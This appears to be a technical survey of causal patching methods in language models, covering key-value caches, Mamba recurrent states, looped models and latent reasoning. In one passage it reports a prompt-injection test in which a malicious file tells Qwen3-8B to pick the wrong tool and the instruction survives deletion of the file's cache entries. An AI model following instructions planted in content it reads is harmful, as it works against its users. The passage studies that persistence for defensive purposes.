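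The lengths don't show how much of the effect comes directly from the cache, because once the model has written "Step 1", that text itself makes "Step 2" likely. Restoring the original entry after the first few tokens and letting generation continue would separate the cache's direct effect from that of the emitted text. In the 17-and-15 case, the emitted text can't explain the different second digit because the first digit is the same, but this rules it out for only that one token.

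Cache steering also differs from an exchange because no donor run contains the edited entry. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the best results came from adding about 0.3 times the average difference to the keys and 6 times the average difference to the values. When the multiplier for the values exceeded 8, accuracy on a science test fell below 52%, compared with about 54% for the unedited model. Success with these vectors shows that cached entries can control later text, but the model may not normally use the same directions to decide whether to reason step by step.

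## Earlier information copied into later cache entries

A cache exchange can show that an entry affects the answer, but not where its information came from. Tokens after a fact can attend to it during prefill, so the keys and values that change the answer may contain only a copy of the fact or a conclusion the model has drawn from it.

It helps to distinguish three places. The origin of a piece of information is the text that first supplied it. Its carriers are the cache entries that hold it when the researcher applies a patch. The point of reading is where an attention head reads it from the carriers and passes it towards the answer.

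### An order status and the entries after it

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* uses the example of a shop whose staff may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Changing the status to "shipped" changes the right decision from cancelling to refusing. The study replaced only the status field's own keys and values with those for the new status. Recovery was −2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% in Gemma-2-9B and 13.7% in Mistral-7B. The paper puts the field's own share of the decision below 1%, which doesn't fit the Mistral figure. Recomputing the later entries as well necessarily gave 100% recovery, because the whole cache then matched a clean run with the new status.

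The later entries might only repeat the status, so another test kept the status fixed and changed one token of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. In three models, swapping that token's entries recovered −0.7% to 0.7%, while swapping the entries after it recovered 99.8% to 100.9%. The later entries therefore carried the decision, either as well as the status or instead of it.

Eight selected positions recovered 74% to 79%, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2 and Mistral, where the selected positions recovered 95% and random ones recovered 48%. Many of the selected positions were punctuation marks and line breaks. Twelve late attention heads that read the selected positions from the decision token recovered 78%.

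Which cache entries affect the decision also depends on whether the model reasons in writing first. When Qwen3-8B did so, replacing the status field's own entries was enough to change the decision completely, probably because the model read the field again. Patching a position can therefore have a large effect after written reasoning even if it has none on an immediate answer.

### Ways to remove a record

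To test whether later entries carry a record, a researcher can compare removing the record alone with removing its traces as well. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, studied how to update a cached history when a fact changes. They used the following operations:

| Operation | What happens to the old record | Later entries | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | gets an attention weight of zero from then on | unchanged | unchanged |
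| Zeroing | zeros replace its keys, its values or both | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rebuilding | stays masked while the model recomputes everything after it | new, computed without the record | unchanged |
| Deleting and recomputing | its text disappears before a new prefill | new, computed without the record | moved |
| Compacting | its entries disappear and later ones close the gap | same content, with keys rotated to fit | moved |

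Deleting the text changes both the content and the positions of later entries. Rebuilding changes only their content, and compacting changes only their positions, so comparing the two can show which change matters.

Zeroing is the hardest to interpret, because a zeroed position still receives some of the attention. Zhou and colleagues zeroed keys, values, or both in nine models, looking for an edit that would weaken the old value's influence without harming answers that should stay the same. No edit did both in every model. In Gemma 4 31B, zeroing the values had the opposite of the intended effect.

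### Who employed the creator of Abe Sapien?

In one of Zhou and colleagues' histories, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later, invented update makes Stanton the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is then Pixar, but it is Dark Horse Comics if the question is about the earlier records.

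Masking the old creator record hides the only text that links Abe Sapien to Mignola, though the model can still read that Mignola works for Dark Horse. But the model computed the cache entries that follow the record while the link between Abe Sapien and Mignola was still visible.

Zhou and colleagues tested 600 such cases, of which 200 required two links, 200 required three and 200 required four. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference and the model stopped by itself.

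| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Historical question** | | | |
| Nothing hidden | 88.2% | 85.8% | 97.0% |
| Old records masked | 74.0% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Masked, then compacted | 74.0% | 81.3% | 82.2% |
| Masked, later entries rebuilt | 32.7% | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| **Current question** | | | |
| Nothing hidden | 82.5% | 46.0% | 82.0% |
| Old records masked | 86.3% | 66.3% | 84.2% |
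| Masked, then compacted | 84.8% | 66.8% | 82.5% |
| Masked, later entries rebuilt | 93.7% | 69.7% | 95.7% |

Rebuilding lowered historical accuracy by 19.8 to 41.3 percentage points compared with masking, while moving the existing entries changed it by at most 1.2 points. The later entries' content, not their position, must therefore account for most of the historical accuracy that remained after masking. The same content reduced the two Qwen models' accuracy on current questions, which rose after rebuilding. Llama's gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

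Knowledge from training can't explain the difference. Among historical questions that a model got wrong without any history, it answered 72% to 80% correctly after masking but only 32% to 57% after the researchers deleted the old records and recomputed. Some of the correct answers after recomputing may be guesses, since a history like the one about Abe Sapien still names both employers.

Accuracy can fall after rebuilding even when the remaining text still implies the answer. In a separate test with a simple rule, rebuilding reduced Gemma 4 31B's correct historical answers from 50 out of 50 to 8, and the model replied "UNKNOWN" in the other 42 cases. The errors in the main experiment look more like a lost link, because after deletion and recomputation the two Qwen models gave the current answer to 41% and 30% of historical questions, compared with 10% and 5% after masking.

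Zhou and colleagues also copied some of the rebuilt entries into the masked cache, a partial cache exchange. Copying the 30% that had changed most lowered Qwen3-4B's historical accuracy from 74.0% to 56.7%, about two fifths of the drop from a full rebuild. Copying a random 30% lowered it to 67.2%. Copying the first 30% after the hidden record did not lower it (75.2%), either because those entries carry little of the link or because later ones carry it too. Unlike the order decision, this link does not seem to depend on a small set of entries.

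### What later entries can supply

Later cache entries seem to preserve connections better than names. They could apparently help the model select "Dark Horse Comics" from the visible text, but they could seldom supply a name that the text no longer contained. In 520 of the 600 cases, the historical answer appeared in the visible text, and the model still answered 84% to 93% of these questions correctly after masking. In the other 80, only a masked record contained the answer, and accuracy fell to between 6% and 25%, from between 54% and 95% with nothing masked.

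Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, found a similar limit in a more controlled test. One record says "register S is online" and a later one says "M mirrors S". After prefill, they removed the first record's cache entries, kept the second's, and asked the model about M. They then changed "online" to "offline" in the removed record, keeping every visible token and position the same.

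In Qwen3-8B, this change produced a different answer that could be scored in 99 cases, and in all 99 the new answer followed the removed value. This shows that the second record's entries can carry the first record's value, but it doesn't show that they always determine the answer. In a repetition with 256 pairs, the removed value affected the answer in only 131.

Accuracy fell when the entries had to convey more information. With two possible values, the model chose correctly 93.4% of the time. With four or eight, it did no better than guessing, and it never reproduced a three-digit number in 192 attempts. Yet linear probes could identify the value almost perfectly in the two-, four- and eight-value tests. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the second record. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 94% of the time when the record's flag "was made consistent with" an earlier result, but 52% when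 it "was written from" that result. Probes could identify the value with either wording, much as they had identified rhymes at the newline that two models hardly used.

Some entries only direct the model to another entry that carries the value. Cai and Cai added "T mirrors M" and asked Gemma-4-12B about T. With the entries for "M mirrors S" present, its answers followed the removed value in 41 cases and the opposite value in none. Without those entries, only two answers followed the removed value. Exchanging the entries for "T mirrors M" might therefore change the answer by changing which entries the model reads, even if the value is at M.

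Cai and Cai did not find the effect in ordinary conversations, where turns that mentioned a topic without stating the answer carried no detectable trace of the removed answer. A deliberately written carrier had an effect of only about 0.018 in the same setting, so the null result rules out large effects better than small ones. In their tests on agents, 242 of 247 runs still gave the right value after the researchers dropped the tool output where it first appeared, but in 232 of the 247 the value also appeared as text elsewhere. A correct answer after the original source is removed therefore doesn't show that the model never needed that source.

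### A repair in the wrong place

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, studied how to make a model behave as if it had never read a passage. In one test, a malicious file contained an instruction for Qwen3-8B to choose the wrong tool. After they deleted the file's cache entries and moved the later ones into the gap, the model still failed in 72 of 100 cases. In 53 of these, it chose the tool specified in the file, so the later entries evidently carried the instruction.

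When a model fails after such a deletion, the deleted content isn't always the cause. In another test, the text gave two numbers for one key, and the researchers removed the first. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly at most 3% of the time after deletion, compared with 100% after recomputation. But when Li and colleagues inspected errors on this task, the usual wrong answer listed the remaining number along with unrelated ones, not the deleted number. The later entries, which were computed before the deletion, may have combined badly with the shortened cache, producing a state that no ordinary prompt would.

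Their own method trains a small add-on to write new keys and values at the erased positions and leaves all later entries unchanged. On the two-number task, this restored Llama's accuracy to 100%. The later entries still reflected the erased passage, but the new keys and values offset their effect. An edit at one position can therefore fully repair the output even when there is a fault somewhere else. The same caution applies to any optimised patch, though a donor's natural value is less likely than a trained one to compensate in this way.

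### Prompt entries in the upper layers

The original prompt's entries can also become unnecessary at some layers. *Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) replaced them from a chosen layer upwards with either zeros or entries from a neutral prompt. The neutral prompt had the same chat template, with the letter "a" filling the space for the user's text. With its cache intact, Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, solved 90 of 100 GSM8K problems.

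The model solved 88% when the top six layers held the neutral entries from the start, 48% when they held zeros, and 1% when the top nine held zeros. Neither replacement did noticeable harm in the top three layers. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed a similar pattern. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content.

The layers below still held the real prompt, however. A new token can read the problem there and carry it upwards in its own residual vector. The model can therefore do without the upper entries when the lower ones are intact, but the upper entries may still contain the problem. Replacing most of the layers at the start ruined the answers with either kind of entry.

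The collapse after zeroing the entries is weaker evidence that the model depends on the template. Zeroed entries take attention away from other tokens, which can disturb a head even if it uses nothing from the prompt. Masking the entries would avoid this problem, but the study did not do this.

Both replacements did less damage after the model had written part of its answer. Replacing the top nine layers with neutral entries after 25 tokens gave 87%, while replacing them with zeros reached that level only after about 170 tokens. But the median answer was 147 tokens long, so many answers had probably ended before a replacement at token 170 could affect them.

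The text a model has written doesn't generally make the prompt redundant. *Random Attention* (2026), a study of cache compression during long reasoning, found that keeping only recent cache entries and none from the prompt reduced accuracy to as little as 9%. Dropping parts of the written reasoning at random did much less harm as long as the prompt's entries were kept.

### A better margin and a worse answer

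Some measures can miss the loss of information that a removed record was still supplying. Zhou and colleagues used 60 pairs of records such as "Duration = 12 hours" and "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". Masking the first record hides the outdated 12, but it also hides the word "hours", which the current answer still needs.

The margin was the log-probability of the current answer minus that of the old one. Masking the old record raised this margin by 7 to 23 nats in all eight models, compared with masking an equal number of unrelated tokens. Yet six of the models gave fewer complete answers than before. In these six, 198 previously complete answers became incomplete, and the margin favoured the current answer in every one.

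A margin can improve while the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probabilities of "18 hours" and "12 hours" fall from −2 and −4 to −5 and −15. The margin between them rises from 2 to 10, although "18 hours" is now about 20 times less likely. In seven of the eight models, the current answer's average log-probability fell, and the old answer's fell further.

In 95 of the 198 lost answers, the unit was missing, vague or wrong. In the other 103, all from Gemma models, the model gave the correct quantity but kept writing until it reached the token limit. A large drop in the current answer's log-probability flagged 86 of the 95 unit errors but only one of the 103 failures to stop. It also falsely flagged 115 of 280 answers that stayed complete.

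When only the number was masked, every model still gave 60 complete answers out of 60. With the whole record masked, Qwen3-32B gave 36 complete answers, compared with 3 after deletion and recomputation. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so later cache entries probably supplied many of the missing units. Qwen3.8-27B still gave 60 complete answers with the whole record masked, but it also has recurrent layers, which the mask did not affect.

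In a patching experiment, a margin is enough to compare two candidate answers, but it can't show that the model would give either of them. Checking the two answers separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, would have revealed the falling probabilities but not the failures to stop. To catch those, a researcher has to let the model generate its whole answer with the patch in place, then check what the answer contains and whether it ends.

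## Recurrent states and other stores besides the cache

In state-space models such as Mamba, each layer has a recurrent state of fixed size instead of a key-value cache. Patching the newest token's residual vector does not replace this state, just as it does not replace a cache. The state is harder to patch selectively than a cache because it has no separate entry for each earlier token. Other designs carry information elsewhere, such as in vectors passed from one loop of the model to the next.

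### A state without separate entries

At token t, a state-space layer computes an input x(t) from the residual vector at that position, then updates its state s and produces an output y:

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t) + D x(t)

A determines how much of the old state is kept, B determines how the new input enters it, and C determines what the layer reads from it. D passes the input directly to the output. The layer scales y with a gate and adds the result to the residual stream. In Mamba, A, B and C vary with the current token.

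A patch on the residual vector at t, below this layer, changes x(t), the gate and the three matrices. It can therefore change how the layer reads the past, much as a new query does in attention. It can't change s(t−1), which the layer computed at earlier tokens. In a decoding step, the newest token's vector is a cut set only together with the previous states of all the layers above it. (Mamba layers also have a short convolution that blends each token's input with those of the three tokens before it, so these recent inputs are a second, smaller store.)

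Suppose A is 0.5, B and C are 1, and D is 0. The first four inputs are 4, 2, 1 and 2 in the recipient run and 8, 2, 1 and 2 in the donor run. The output in the recipient run is 3 at the third token and 3.5 at the fourth, while in the donor run it is 4 at both.

| Donor value written into the recipient run | Recovery at third token | Recovery at fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Input at first token | 100% | 100% |
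| State after second token | 100% | 100% |
| Input at third token | 0% | 0% |
| Output at third token | 100% | 0% |

The third token's input is the same in both runs, so copying it does nothing. Copying the third token's output restores that output but leaves the recurrent state unchanged, so the model still processes the fourth token from the recipient's state.

A researcher can overwrite the key and value of one earlier word in a cache. In the recurrent example, the recipient's state after three tokens is 3, but inputs of 0, 0 and 3 would have produced the same state. Changing the first input from 4 to 8 would mean adding a quarter of the difference to the state, which requires knowing both inputs and all the decay since then.

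In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried a related correction in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They calculated how much one token contributed to a later token's output and subtracted it, but the model could often still use information from the earlier token because the convolution had already mixed it into the next three inputs. A nonlinear step after the convolution makes the amount carried over this way hard to calculate.

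Reading a single token from the state is also only approximate. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit in which the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by its own key. Multiplying the state by a query retrieves the input with the matching key, plus a fraction of every other input whose key overlaps with the query. If the matching key scores 1 and another key scores 0.1, the result includes a tenth of the other input.

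### Early causal tracing in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues also carried out the first detailed causal tracing of Mamba, on 400 facts. They swapped the subject of each prompt, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a sentence about the sport he played, and restored single residual vectors. As in transformers, the vectors that mattered were at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. After layer 46 of 64, restoring the vector at the last token recovered the answer almost completely, even though the layers above still held states from the prompt with the swapped subject.

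They also patched the output of the state-space step (y in the equations above), but not the carried state s. These patches had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt. Later tokens in the same layer still read the recipient's state, so the weak effect at the subject doesn't show that the state there is unimportant. In another test, they replaced the inputs to this step at the subject's tokens with an average, which stopped the subject from entering the state. The probability of the right answer then dropped sharply around layers 43 to 48, so the state seems to carry information about the subject to later tokens in those layers.

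*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similarly high recovery in a small Mamba model trained on two formal tasks. Patching the residual vector at the answer position recovered 97.5% of the logit gap on parity (whether a count is odd or even) and 98.4% on matching brackets. But only one block remained above the patch, so only one layer's state could have counteracted it. The result therefore provides little evidence about patches in the middle of the network.

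### Reading concepts from the state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked which concepts a reader could recover from the residual stream and which from the recurrent state. They studied three generations of Mamba, the hybrid Nemotron-3.5 and, for comparison, the transformer Pythia-2.8B.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a matrix of average derivatives:

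J = average of ∂Z/∂s(t)

Z is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors over the positions in a passage. Each entry of J measures how much one number in Z changes when one number in the state increases slightly. Multiplying a state by J converts it into the final layer's coordinates, and the model's vocabulary matrix then ranks the tokens. The residual-stream lens has the same form, with the residual vector in place of the state. Wang and Reid computed the averages from 1,000 Wikipedia passages and didn't train the lens to recognise any concept.

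The main state lens includes effects that pass through later states of the same layer. A second version counts only what the layer reads out at the current token.

They tested the lenses on prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as an unstated step in a question or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The score depends on the concept's best rank in any layer. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one that ranks hundredth or lower scores 0. These are the results for Mamba-2:

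| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both | State with its entries shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

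The state scored higher than the residual stream on every task, but part of its lead on order of operations comes from a weak residual lens. A trained linear decoder scored 0.666 on the same residual vectors, which reduces the gap from 0.34 to 0.13. On typo correction, no other residual reader scored above 0.303.

In the other Mamba models, the state beat the residual stream on four or five of the six tasks. Those counts use whichever state lens did better on each task, which slightly favours the state. Reading both together beat the residual stream alone on at least five tasks in every Mamba model. Wang and Reid conclude that the two are complementary, although combining two noisy readings of the same information could also improve the score.

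### Earlier concepts at later tokens

In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to name what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. In layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. Mamba-2 answered correctly, but the high rank of "Seattle" doesn't show that the model used it, since answering requires identifying only the state, Washington.

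Another prompt gave the opposite pattern. For a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 still gave the right month number.

Wang and Reid ran a more systematic test with lists of 80 words. As each list grew, they counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five predictions in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, they recovered an average of 7.5 words from the state in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. When they read only a small subset of Mamba-1's layers, the average was 0.3, so these counts depend on which layers are read and don't measure the model's total memory.

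Pythia's score of 2.1 comes from its residual vectors alone. Pythia keeps earlier words in its key-value cache, which the experiment didn't read. A fair comparison between the two ways of storing the past would need a lens for cached keys and values.

### Changing the state

Wang and Reid also edited the states. They took two directions from the lens, a for the concept in the prompt and b for the one they wanted to put in its place, and compared two ways of replacing a with b. An exchange swaps the amounts of a and b in the vector. Their new method, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from a towards b:

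edited vector = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Suppose a stands for France, b for Canada, and the two directions are at right angles. If the vector contains 3 units of France and 1 of Canada, an exchange gives 1 of France and 3 of Canada, and guarded steering gives 0 and 4. If it contains −2 units of France and 1 of Canada, an exchange gives 1 and −2, which reduces the Canada component, while guarded steering gives −4 and 3.

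The easier test asked the model to name something, such as a country, and counted a success if the new concept entered the top five predictions. Guarded steering had these success rates:

| Model | Residual stream only | Recurrent state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 97% | 79% | 100% |

Random changes of the same size to the state succeeded in less than 3% of cases. Exchanging the two concepts in the state succeeded in 7% of cases in Mamba-1 and at most 1% in the other models. In Mamba-2, guarded steering succeeded in 77% of cases at the same sites, so someone who had tried only the exchange might have wrongly concluded that the state has no influence on the answer.

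In the harder test, the model had to use the new concept. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a physicist's first name, the answer should be "Isaac". The table gives the number of requested answers out of 90 with guarded steering.

| Model | Residual stream only | Recurrent state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
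| Mamba-3 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 16 | 5 | 1 |

With both edits in place, all four models answered "Newton" to the question about Einstein. The edit had made the word more likely without making the model use it in the question.

In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 cases, including one where the model also gave that answer without an edit. When the residual edit was added, the model gave the requested answer in none of these cases, and in 11 of them it named the new concept instead. For example, replacing an elephant with a snake should have changed the answer to "tongue". The state edit alone produced "tongue", but the two edits together produced "snake".

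The residual edit seems to have dominated the output. Alone, it made Mamba-3 name the new concept in 63 of the 90 cases, compared with 74 when the state edit was added. Both edits acted at full strength at every position in the prompt, including the last one, where the residual vector leads directly to the next token. An earlier version of the method, without the sign guard, produced 3 requested answers when it edited the residual stream, 12 when it edited the state and 14 when it edited both. So the interference depends on how the researcher edits the two sites, and a joint edit doesn't always undo a state edit that works alone.

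How readable a concept was proved a poor guide to its causal role. Mamba-2's state gave the best readings of its intermediate concepts, but editing that state produced only two requested answers, one of which the model also gave without an edit. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from the state at every token in the middle half of the network, all 37 correct answers stayed correct. The residual stream may have supplied the same concepts, so this result doesn't show that the state is unused. It does mean that the high recovery scores aren't evidence that the model uses the state.

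All these edits use directions computed in advance. They show that changing a state can change the output, but not how much of a natural difference between two prompts the state carries. To measure that, a researcher could run two prompts, swap their states and recent convolution inputs in every layer, and process the same next token. This full swap must make each run produce the other's output, and swapping one layer at a time would then narrow down which layers carry the difference. The prompts could differ in length, unlike in a cache exchange, because the state has no slots for positions. Mamba-3 needs extra care because the coordinates of its state rotate from one token to the next.

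### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Hybrid models contain attention layers and recurrent layers, so a patch on the newest token's residual vector misses both the key-value cache and the recurrent state. Exchanging the cache leaves the recurrent state unchanged, and the mask in the Qwen3.8-27B experiment also left it unchanged.

Wang and Reid's combined reading of Nemotron covers the residual stream and the recurrent state but omits the attention cache. It beat the residual lens on four of six tasks, but a concept it missed could still have been in the cache.

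The Nemotron edits don't cleanly compare the cache with the recurrent state. The residual edit covered 27 layers at every prompt position, so it also changed the keys and values that attention layers computed from the edited vectors. The state edit covered only 12 layers and could affect the cache only through those layers' outputs. With the method that lacks the sign guard, the residual edit produced 31 of 90 requested answers and the state edit produced none. These results are weak evidence of how a natural fact is divided between cache and state.

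In hybrid language models, recurrent and ordinary attention layers also depend on each other. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that linear attention, a type of recurrent layer, helps build the query, while ordinary attention performs the lookup. Cheng and colleagues found that an early layer can also prepare the key at the word to be retrieved. A recurrent state could therefore determine which cached word the model retrieves, even if the state holds none of that word's content.

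Suppose two runs have different histories but process the same token next. Replacing both the cache and the recurrent state in one run with the donor's must reproduce the donor's output. Replacing each one separately gives the other two runs needed to measure their interaction. Also patching the residual stream at a chosen layer would show how much of the effect has reached the current token by that layer.

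### Looped models

A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces an output. The vector passed from one loop to the next is an ordinary residual vector, but the effect of patching it may not last through later loops. Wang and Reid's companion paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), compares two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times and feeds an encoding of the input back in at the start of each loop.

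Ouro runs each layer four times in a forward pass, so a hook on one layer fires four times, and ordinary recording code keeps only the last value. A researcher who saves a donor vector this way may mistakenly write a vector from loop 4 into loop 1.

Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another partway through Ouro's calculation, for example so that a question about one country would get the answer for another. Editing loops 2, 3 and 4 together changed the answer as intended in 38% of cases, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone, 29% for loop 3 alone and 25% for loop 4 alone.

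Edits to a single loop failed for different reasons depending on the loop. When an edit in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop but fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4. The later loops had rebuilt the original answer from information the edit had not changed, returning it to first place. When an edit in loop 4 failed, the new answer typically rose only to rank 11 because the original answer was already well established.

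Removing information had the same weakness. Removing one concept's direction from loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, which looks like a null result, but removing ten directions left only six answers correct. Later loops could apparently make up for the loss of one direction but not of ten.

A complete patch of every position at one point in Ouro would be a cut set for the next token. This isn't true of Huginn, because the encoded input enters again at the next repetition. Wang and Reid tested this route on three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, replacing the repeated input with the other prompt's from various points onward and leaving the carried vectors unchanged. The model switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few repetitions received the new input. Patching only the carried vectors could therefore give a null result because the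 model keeps receiving the original input.

They also cut off the repeated input halfway through the repetitions. The correct answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because Huginn never runs without that input in normal use.

Patches on the carried vectors do work in other looped models. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small models to follow a chain of relations from a starting entity. In one design, which reads the input only once, they copied the vectors at the fifth position from donor prompts with the same relations but a different starting entity. This produced the donor's final answer in 73.4% of 64 cases after 14 steps, although the models had trained on at most 11.

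In Liang and colleagues' other design, which reads the input again at every loop, the donor's timing mattered because a relation's vector changes after the model has used it. When they replaced an unused relation's vector with its own later version, the model skipped the relation, and accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used vectors raised accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of equal length had no effect. The original and replacement vectors came from the same token in the same prompt, so a donor from the wrong loop can make a patch fail even when its content is right.

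### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models reason in a series of vectors instead of written words. In CODI, each latent step produces a vector that becomes the input to the next step. The answer position can also attend to all the latent positions, so their keys and values store the intermediate results. Patching the residual stream at a late step does not change the keys and values from earlier steps.

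Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer version with six latent steps on arithmetic with remainders. The model multiplies the first two inputs, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. It then does the same with that result and the third input. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

They changed the second input, which made the intermediate result wrong, and restored residual vectors from the correct run:

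| Position of the patch | Share of answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Token that starts the reasoning, after layer 2 | 100% |
| First latent step | about 80% |
| Second latent step, early layers | about 70% |
| Late latent steps | 0% |

The intermediate result was readable at all six steps, with an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, so its absence can't explain the zeros at the late steps. An early patch changes later steps because each step receives the previous step's vector, but by the time of a late patch, the earlier steps have already stored their wrong results.

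Blocking attention supports this explanation. When the answer position couldn't attend to the latent steps or the tokens that mark their start and end, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Access to any one of the first four steps restored most of the accuracy. Steps 3 and 4 can therefore supply the intermediate result when the answer position reads nothing else from the latent sequence, but in the patched run the answer position could also read the wrong result from steps 1 and 2.

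The third input reached the answer position by a separate route. When Liang and Pan corrupted this input, patching the latent steps recovered nothing, and patching the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%.

### Several residual streams

Models with hyper-connections have several residual streams in parallel and mix them at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams. Its update is

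new streams = H_res · old streams + H_postᵀ · F(H_pre · old streams)

H_pre combines the four streams into one vector, F is the layer's usual computation, H_post distributes the result across the streams, and H_res mixes the existing streams. Patching one stream leaves the other three unchanged, so any cut set confined to one layer must include all four streams at every position. Peng and colleagues patched one stream at a time and found that streams 0 and 2 affected the output more than streams 1 and 3.

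They then set two streams to zero, restored one of them and measured how much of the KL divergence disappeared. The mixing matrices stayed at their original values, so the test does not measure any effect a patch might have by changing the mixing.

| Pair set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
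| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

The recoveries of 75% and 81% for streams 0 and 2 seem to be weak evidence of redundancy, though Peng and colleagues interpret them as showing that either stream can replace much of what the pair supplied. Similar figures can arise without redundancy. Suppose removing each stream adds an equal error to the logits, in the same direction. Restoring one stream then halves the total error, and because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, this removes about 75% of the divergence. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes a small error and zeroing two of the four streams is a large disturbance.

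Within one pair, restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stayed at zero recovered 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1 while stream 3 stayed at zero, even though the two streams had quite similar activations. Similar activations therefore don't show that patching one stream can substitute for patching the other.
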